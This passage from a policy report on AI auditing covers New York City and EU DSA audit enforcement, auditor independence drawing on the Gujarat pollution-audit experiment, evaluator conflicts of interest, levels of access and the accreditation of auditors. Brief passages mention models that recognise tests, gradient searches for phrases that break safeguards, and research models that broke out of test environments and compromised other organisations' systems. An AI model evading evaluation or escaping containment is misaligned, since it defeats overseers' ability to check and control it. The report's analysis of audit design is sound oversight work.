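The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had gained money and staff and become more aggressive. That assessment covered the department's enforcement in general,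 and more inspectors would not bring the lender's 30% screener within the law.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

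### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers far more than AI, but many of its duties concern algorithms that recommend posts, target adverts or remove content. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated as meeting this threshold, so a missing audit is easy to spot. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) identified two services, Temu and XNXX.com, that had not published their audit reports by December 2025.

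Accounting firms audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists EY as the auditor of ten, Deloitte of four and KPMG of three. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

Auditors give a conclusion on each obligation and usually an overall opinion. The two levels look very different:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
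|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The first-round count of 18 includes qualified opinions. It comes from Compact's *From regulation to reality*, which KPMG staff wrote, and the other figures come from KPMG's study. KPMG audited some of these platforms itself, and its percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

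A few failures are enough to make an overall audit opinion negative. A platform with 80 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would pass them all only 0.7% of the time (0.94^80). Real failures tend to cluster, but the calculation shows why readers learn little from "19 of 23 failed" and more from the results for particular duties.

### What the platforms changed

By KPMG's count, compliance improved most clearly on recommender systems. Between 13% and 25% of conclusions on these duties were negative in the first round, and none were in the second. Negative conclusions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%. Several platforms also stopped showing minors any adverts, a change users could notice.

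Other results got worse. Auditors reached negative conclusions in 43% of reports, up from 15%, on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG also found little evidence that short-term fixes had lasted.

Changes in auditors and their methods, as well as in platforms, can affect this trend. X is the clearest example. In the first round, FTI found that X had failed to properly assess how its recommender system and other features contributed to risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Zornetta counted nine requirements that X had failed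 in the first round. For the second round, KPMG found no negative conclusions on individual obligations, although the overall opinion on X was still negative. X may have fixed some of the nine faults, but the negative conclusions on the risk duties disappeared without X making the changes FTI had recommended.

### What critics found in the reports

BDO was following advice from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. EY left 14 provisions out of its conclusions on Facebook for this reason, including those on systemic risk and the protection of minors. The public therefore learned least about the duties where the Commission already suspected a problem. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found no legal basis for skipping these duties.

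Holznagel also criticised the audit criteria. EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions, and its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook treats users as "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition only checks whether Facebook follows its own rule, even though the law may require a stricter one. However, the audits did make Facebook's rule public.

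The most worrying gap for anyone designing AI audits concerns the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-round reports and found equally thin evidence about age checks. The DSA bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages. YouTube's auditors claimed to have validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure.

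KPMG was more open in its audit of TikTok, saying it could not establish whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues noted that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions based on unsupported claims. If that pattern continues, companies will prefer auditors who do not disclose what they could not test.

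A tougher auditor can also be wrong. FTI concluded that X gave researchers proper access to public data, but Zornetta notes that the Commission, in its preliminary findings, accused X of failing to do so.

Platforms began publishing the third round of risk reports in late November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. The Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as the deadline for meeting the extra duties this brings.

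### Four enforcement choices

A regulator needs a register of who is covered. The EU can compile its own list because it has only a few dozen services to designate. A city with thousands of employers needs them to register themselves, including those that use a hiring tool but claim an exemption. Employers that claim one should have to give the reason, so that a false claim becomes a violation the regulator can prove. Vendors could file customer lists as a check. If a vendor reports 120 customers in the city and only 70 have registered, the regulator can contact the other 50.

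**Complaints or proactive checks.** Complaints cost little and can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but a regulator needs random checks to estimate how common violations are. If it inspects 100 employers chosen at random and finds violations at 20, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. A sensible plan would have inspectors spend part of their time on random checks and the rest on the employers most likely to be violating the rules.

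**Penalties.** A fine deters only if companies expect to be caught, so better detection can deter as much as a much larger fine. Suppose a bias audit costs $20,000 and the regulator catches one in 17 employers that skip it, roughly the ratio of the city's findings to the Comptroller's. Skipping the audit then saves money on average unless the fine is above $340,000 (17 × $20,000). New York's maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, so the fine for a single violation would take 227 days to reach that amount. If the regulator caught half of the offenders, a fine of $40,000 would be enough, and a single violation would reach it in 27 days. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but KPMG counted only one fine from the Commission's first 15 investigations. Scott and Jahangir report a later one of €550 million for AliExpress.

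The heaviest penalties should be for hiding a system, lying to the auditor or failing to fix a fault. An automatic fine for a bad audit result gives companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

**A duty to repair.** New York does not require repairs. Under the DSA, a platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations in a published report, but it can decline them if it gives reasons, as X did. A stronger rule would give the lender 90 days to fix a serious fault and require the auditor to retest the system. If the lender disputed the finding, the regulator would have to rule within a fixed time. A second test six months later would show whether the repair had lasted.

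### Measures of success

The number of audits filed is easy to count, but it would go up even if every audit were worthless. Better measures follow a fault from discovery to repair, and then look for a change in people's lives:

| Measure | Where the figures come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered systems with a current audit | The register, plus random checks for unregistered systems | Companies may redefine their systems to leave the register |
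| Share of known faults that the first auditor missed | Repeat audits of a random sample | The second auditor can miss faults too |
| Share of serious faults repaired and still absent six months later | Retests | Auditors may start calling serious faults minor |
| Gap in refusal rates between similar applicants from different groups | Lenders' decision records | A lender can close the gap by refusing more of everyone |
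| Wrongful refusals corrected | Appeals and complaints | The number can rise just because more people know how to appeal |
| Cost per fault repaired | Audit fees, staff time and the regulator's budget | It leaves out faults that companies fixed before the audit |

### A study that could show whether audits reduce harm

Even good metrics don't show what caused a change. If the gap in refusals shrinks after a law takes effect, the reason could be a stronger economy or a better model from the vendor. New York City gave all covered employers the same start date, so it couldn't compare them with similar local employers that were not under the duty.

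A phased introduction would create one. Suppose a state wants to audit 400 lenders. It draws lots, and 200 start in 2028 and the other 200 in 2030. All 400 report the same decision data from 2027 onwards, since otherwise the regulator would see the outcomes of only the audited lenders. Over the first two years, the average gap in refusal rates between similar applicants falls from 10 percentage points to 7 among the audited lenders, and from 10 to 9 among those still waiting. The estimated effect of the audits is the difference between the two changes:

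(10 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 2 percentage points

Whether a 2-point difference could be due to chance depends on how much lenders vary. If the changes at individual lenders have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is 8 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.8, so the difference is 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 lenders, 20 in each group, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the study could easily miss a real 2-point effect.

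Three things could distort the comparison. Lenders in the later group may fix their systems before they are audited, which would make the audits look less effective than they are. A vendor that repairs a model for an audited customer will probably send the same update to its other customers, including those not yet audited. The state could address this by randomly assigning vendors to groups, along with all their customers, but it would then need many vendors for a reliable answer. Finally, lenders can narrow the gap by lending less, so the study should also track total approvals and repayments.

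A fair objection to the lottery is that some applicants would wait two more years for protection. This matters less if there are too few auditors to cover all 400 lenders at once, because some applicants would have to wait anyway. If the legislature still refuses, researchers could compare lenders just above and just below a size threshold, such as 10,000 applicants a year. That would be weaker evidence, because some lenders may stay below the threshold on purpose and the result may not apply to the largest ones.

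The lottery could also test whether compulsory repair helps. Half of the early group would have to repair serious faults within 90 days, while the other half would only have to publish their audits. If the gap shrank equally in both halves, compulsory repair would add little. If it shrank only where repair was compulsory, a law like New York's would have to require more than publication to help job applicants.

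## Keeping auditors independent and giving them access

A duty to repair helps only if the auditor finds the fault and reports it honestly. Under most of the laws described so far, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays it, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The auditor also depends on the company for data, software and staff interviews.

### How the paying client bends an audit

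Suppose the lender's credit model treats one group unfairly and the lender wants a clean report. Before signing a contract, it can ask several firms how they would measure fairness. If each firm has an independent 30% chance of proposing a method that the model would pass, a lender that asks four firms has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) of finding at least one such firm, even if all four answer honestly.

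Once the work begins, the auditor has an incentive to please the client so that the contract is renewed. A $150,000 audit renewed for five years brings in $750,000, and a harsh first report puts $600,000 of that at risk. Consulting for the same client can bring in more than the audit, and individual auditors may hope for a job at the company. The lender can also narrow the audit's scope, for instance by excluding car loans, so that the report is accurate but omits the worst results.

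Credit ratings, which bond issuers usually pay for, provide some evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

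### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and the other researchers then tested what happens when the incentives change. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996, and the plants hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed a firm to lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

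The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers drew lots, moved about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within two weeks.
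- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

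Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

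The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator took its most severe measures in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### What carries over to AI

The incentives are much the same for AI auditors, so the main result probably applies to them too. Repeat measurements would be easier for some AI audits, because a second auditor who recalculates the lender's approval ratio from the same log should get the same number, while pollution can change between two visits.

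Such checks need not cost much. Suppose 400 lenders each had a $150,000 audit and a regulator repeated the main calculations for 20% of them at $40,000 each. The checks would cost $3.2 million, or $8,000 per lender. If an auditor falsified 15 reports, the regulator would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) of checking at least one. A single falsified report would still go unchecked 80% of the time, so the penalty has to be heavy.

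Judgement is much harder to re-check. Two competent teams attacking the same AI purchasing agent may find different faults, and a regulator could mistake an honest difference for leniency. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could adapt this by giving audit firms a copy of a credit model with a known fault inserted.

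Three other differences matter. First, plants cleaned up because the regulator punished bad readings. New York City's hiring law has no penalty for a bad impact ratio, so more honest audits there might change little. Second, the researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can test frontier models. A lottery among three firms offers little protection. Third, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the trial did not test whether companies would accept a compulsory levy.

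The trial also could not show which of the four parts caused the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it relieves | What it leaves |
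|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may know little about the company's kind of system |
| Pooled fees | The company can't withhold payment after a bad report | If the company still chooses the auditor, leniency still wins business |
| Appointment by a regulator | The company can't shop, and the regulator can match skills to systems | The regulator may have favourites or face political pressure |
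| Rotation | The auditor has less time to grow close to one client | The company can look for another lenient firm each time |
| Ban on consulting | The auditor isn't protecting a larger contract | The auditor still wants the next audit fee |
| Cooling-off period | The auditor can't move straight to a job with the client | Fewer experts may be willing to become auditors |

Rotation alone looks weak, since Gujarat's three-year limit had not stopped false reports. When Congress tightened financial auditing rules in 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but it did not become law.

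The remedies also depend on one another. If a law fixed the fee but let the lender choose the auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If it assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of the work, they would skip tests. If it raised the fee without checking the work, they would earn more for the same report. For lenders, the best combination is probably a lottery among firms qualified to audit credit models, a pooled fee, random re-checks and a ban on consulting. An assignment could last three years, because a new auditor needs time to learn the lender's systems. In financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for the same reason.

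Regulators could choose auditors themselves instead of by lottery, but others would need to be able to check their choices. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House framework for evaluating frontier models because the government would not disclose its criteria or the identity of its "trusted partners". Government testers can also be close to industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI, the federal centre that tests models under agreements with their developers, may be rigorous on security but is not independent of industry influence. A regulator that appoints auditors should publish each appointment and the reasons for it.

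### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to AI developers, so developers would no longer choose who audits them. Fees from industry would fund the system. The government would oversee the audit firms directly, which would let it add re-checks like those in Gujarat.

Paying the fees would be voluntary, which is this arrangement's weak point. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, leaving members to pay for a system that mostly examined careful companies. Congress could make membership compulsory, or a government could buy AI only from members.

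The federation wants private auditors partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure and steer audits towards friendly firms. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make that harder than appointing them case by case would. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as its model. It urges governments to set up trusted institutions before a disaster forces them to.

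### AEF-1 and its critic

Evaluators have also set minimum conditions for themselves in AEF-1, a document from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. Under AEF-1, the company that provides a system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular ties, such as shareholdings and employment.

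Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have serious loopholes. The post continues an exchange in which Bak-Coleman wrote about the forum members' ties to the AI industry and people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1.

The first objection is that the checklist question covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the recorded answer was "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, but the question did not require METR to reveal the talks, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have left them out.

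Another objection is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar the company's rivals from doing so. Evaluators must, however, disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Other objections are that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

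The objection about jobs is the most convincing and the easiest to fix. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same and add pending job offers. A complete ban on past ties would exclude many people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at the companies. When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator who had recently worked for the company being audited could help run the tests, while someone else wrote and signed the conclusion.

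The leverage developers get from controlling future access is harder to remove. If a developer can choose whom to let in next time, even an evaluator who takes no money has a reason to please it. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that Redwood is mostly free of this problem because it could survive without official relationships with developers. An organisation that mainly tests unreleased models depends on those relationships.

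### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. The last column gives examples for the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to enter inputs and see outputs | How the system responds to the cases the auditor tries | Two identical applications with different postcodes get different scores |
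| White-box | The model's internal workings | Weaknesses and hidden abilities that ordinary questions may miss | The credit model gives heavy weight to an input that closely tracks ethnicity |
| Documentation, or "outside-the-box" | Training data, code, design records, deployment details and internal test results | How the problem arose, and where to test next | The vendor had found the same gap in its own tests |

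Black-box access works well when the auditor knows what to look for, but less well when the number of possible inputs is enormous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word phrases, so an auditor attacking the lender's chatbot can't try them all. With white-box access, the auditor can search for phrases likely to break the safeguards by using *gradients*, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden rather than absent.

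*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the legal minimum, because it gives auditors concrete evidence about the actual system without requiring them to understand its internals. The paper is less convincing where it treats black-box results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since some models can now recognise tests. Its proposed minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

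White-box access usually excludes the training data, so it does not replace documentation. For a lender, documentation may be more valuable than white-box access. A simple credit model might have only 20 inputs, and an auditor could read the weight on each one in an afternoon. But the auditor would need the vendor's records to learn that the training data contained almost no applicants under 25.

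Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose defined levels of access because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A law could likewise set a minimum number of working days for the audit and list the records the auditor must receive before testing starts.

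Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for evaluators inside the company to have the same access as employees. It argues mainly that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the proposal.

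An audit report should describe what access the auditor had, because a finding of no bias means much less if the auditor saw only a summary. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot properly interpret a result without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

The deeper an auditor's access, the more damage a leak could do. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported study by the British think tank RUSI, uses a matrix to match types of access with their security risks, so that a company can choose controls to suit the access it grants.

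For a credit model, ordinary precautions will often be enough. The auditor can work on the lender's premises, on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too secret to share directly, though someone would have to check the summary for accuracy.

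Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. If the vendor of a CV screener sees the auditor's 300 unusual CVs beforehand, it can tune the software to pass on those CVs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an access arrangement has to protect both parties.

One technical answer is *confidential computing*, in which special hardware keeps data and software hidden even from the machine's owner. The vendor could load its model and the auditor could load the tests without either seeing what the other had loaded. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a version for white-box audits. The auditor would receive signals from inside the model but not its raw parameters, and the system would limit how much information could leave.

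Limiting how much data can leave each day makes it much slower to steal a model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If only 10 megabytes could leave each day, copying the whole model would take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. The limit reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a thief might still learn something valuable from much less than a full copy.

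### When the developer decides who gets in

Developers of frontier models have recently promised outsiders more access, and commentators have questioned its value. In September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that evaluation results would be useful. In October, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

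How much outsiders learn from an evaluation depends largely on who controls its terms. If the developer picks the evaluator, decides what to show and can end the arrangement after a bad report, they will learn mostly what the developer is willing to reveal. A better agreement would run for a fixed period, let the evaluator choose the tests and publish without the developer's approval, and require the developer to give written reasons for refusing any request for access. The evaluator could then list the refusals in the report.

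Even when a developer cooperates, outsiders depend heavily on its honesty. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. But Holz notes that nobody outside the companies could reproduce or verify what had happened.

Buck describes a further dilemma for evaluators who are refused information. If they give the company a low score, they may be wrong, and the company can then dismiss the score as ignorant. If they make their best guess, they reward companies for hiding bad news. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. An auditor with a legal mandate can do better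 by giving no opinion on that point and reporting the refusal to the regulator. The law should treat an unjustified refusal as a violation in itself.

### Protecting auditors and holding them to account

People who test AI systems without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and noted that a company can restrict the accounts researchers need and block many of their requests. A *safe harbour* would protect people who test in good faith and follow set rules, either from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) or from having the company suspend their accounts (a technical one).

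Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported broad support for both kinds among speakers at a workshop in October 2024. Software security already has legal protections, established reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI had no comparable routine. If a tester finds a fault in a model that other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whom to tell. The lender's chatbot might have the fault without the lender ever hearing of it.

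Hired auditors need different protection, because their contracts may require silence. A law could void any clause that stops an auditor from reporting a serious danger to the regulator. It could also require a lender that dismisses an auditor halfway through the work to explain why to the regulator, since dismissal is an easy way to hide a bad result.

Auditors should still be liable for careless work. The lender can usually sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a rejected loan applicant has no contract with the auditor. Investors face a similar problem in financial auditing. Since a House of Lords ruling in 1990, English courts have generally not let people sue a company's auditor just because they relied on a careless report when buying shares. An AI law without liability rules could leave the people with the most at stake unable to sue.

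Contracts often cap the damages an auditor has to pay. Suppose an audit firm can save $50,000 by skipping tests and has a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over it. If the contract limits damages to the firm's $150,000 fee, the expected cost of skipping the tests is $7,500. Damages would have to exceed $1 million before the expected cost outweighed the saving. However, unlimited liability could drive small audit firms out of business or stop them from entering the market. One compromise is to let affected people claim up to a fixed multiple of the fee and to require auditors to carry insurance for that amount.

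Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors too, but only for those who follow established best practices, to avoid creating a "liability gap". This would protect a firm that tested the lender's model properly and missed an unusual fault, but not one that relied on the lender's summary and never opened the decision log.

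## Deciding who may audit and supervising them

An auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can still do poor work. A mandate therefore has to settle who may carry out audits and who checks the auditors. Government inspectors could do the audits, private firms could do them under supervision, or the two could share the work.

### Public inspectors, private auditors or a mixture

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in the United States, including those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then ranked the regimes by how much of this work public bodies did. Government involvement tended to be greater where:

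- failures could badly harm outsiders
- experts were unsure how large the risks were
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- auditors needed sensitive information
- a few companies dominated the industry

Aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three steps. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for regulators to be so involved, and the devices do less harm when they fail. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the devices' security, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

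This pattern describes how American governments have divided the work, but it doesn't establish which division works best. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes was effective, and nine cases are too few to establish cause and effect. Their measures were also rough. They judged uncertainty about risks partly by the length of the relevant ISO standards, for example. Aviation shows why the pattern should not be read as advice. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

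For the most capable AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals or concern critical risks such as national security. Private firms could audit governance and security under public oversight. A jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff for this.

The study leaves out audits of finished products, so it makes no recommendation about the lender's credit model, but its five conditions still help in deciding who should audit it. A biased credit model can do serious harm, but the harm is familiar, the main calculation is standard and there are hundreds of lenders. These facts favor private auditors under public supervision. The regulator could write the formula for the approval ratio, a private firm could collect the evidence and apply the formula, and the regulator could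 recheck a sample of the results.

Supporters of private auditing also expect it to attract better people. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that a market for licensed verifiers would draw in former AI company engineers and insurance veterans. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. The regulators could also compete by being lenient, so the market depends on a licensing authority that notices leniency and is willing to take licences away.

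### Credentials, certified methods and approved firms

A government can control the quality of audits through the people who do them, the methods they use or the firms that employ them. The UK has considered all three.

| Control | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for people | An auditor passes an exam, gains experience and can lose the credential for misconduct | The employer may give a qualified auditor two days for a ten-day job |
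| Certification of methods | Experts confirm that a test measures what it is supposed to measure | An auditor may apply a good method carelessly or to the wrong data |
| Accreditation or licensing of firms | An outside body checks a firm's staff, procedures, independence and past work | The firm may send its best people only when assessors are watching |

A firm without accreditation can often still sell audits, but a firm that works without a required licence breaks the law. Registration is usually the least demanding of the three, because a firm may only have to give its details and pay a fee.

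The best control depends on the type of audit. Certifying a method makes sense for an impact ratio, which every auditor should calculate the same way. It suits red-teaming less well, because attackers keep inventing techniques and a certified list of attacks would soon be out of date, so it matters more who does the work. Firms need checking in either case, since only a firm can keep proper records, rotate staff and pay for mistakes.

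### One accreditation chain, from top to bottom

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Three organisations were involved in the certification.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American non-profit, is at the top. ANAB assesses certifiers by reading their procedures, visiting their offices and watching their auditors at work with a client. Accreditors from other countries review ANAB.

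Schellman, the certifier, is in the middle. ANAB accredited it in 2024 to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Schellman's auditors examined Anthropic's policies, roles and routines for managing AI, and the firm then issued the certificate. Anthropic, the certified company, is at the bottom.

At that time, accreditors had only the general rules for certifiers of management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and no finished international standard for AI certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, now provides one. It adds requirements for what audit teams must know about AI and how certifiers calculate the time an audit needs. The time rule matters because a certifier can easily win business by offering a quicker and cheaper audit.

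Each organisation checks only the one below it. ANAB can find that a certifier's auditors lack training, but it doesn't examine the certified company's models. The company pays the certifier that checks it, and the certifier pays its accreditor. The EU limits competitive pressure on accreditors by allowing each country only one national accreditor, which may not compete for customers, while American certifiers can choose among several.

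A firm with no accreditation can also issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the lender's vendor presents a certificate, the lender should look for the accreditor's mark and confirm with the accreditor that the certifier is approved to certify AI management systems.

### How an EU country designates a notified body

The EU also requires approval from a public authority. A testing organisation that wants to assess biometric systems under the AI Act applies to the *notifying authority* in its own country. It must show that it is independent of the companies it will assess, employs enough competent staff, can protect confidential material and has liability insurance. A certificate from the national accreditor is the usual evidence, but the organisation can submit other documents instead.

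If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate and two months if it did not. If nobody objects, the organisation becomes a notified body and can work for customers anywhere in the EU. The national authority must keep monitoring it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate doubts about a body's competence.

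Countries have been slow to designate assessment bodies, which was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists the bodies designated under each law, and a vendor of biometric software should check it before planning a launch.

The EU had too few auditors when its stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021. Only about 20 notified bodies, the organizations that assess devices, had been designated under the new rules, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. Manufacturers faced long waits, and the EU later gave many older devices extra years to comply. Strict selection of auditors may be worthwhile, but a government has to begin it well before the audits become compulsory.

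### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California tried to require audits before it had decided who could do them. The legislature removed audit requirements from several bills, including SB 53 on frontier developers and SB 243 on companion chatbots. In a July 2026 analysis, written before the final amendments to SB 813, the California Assembly's privacy committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors' competence, standards and accountability. Business groups had called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

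SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, are meant to provide that framework. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must describe their qualifications, tests and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and these must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

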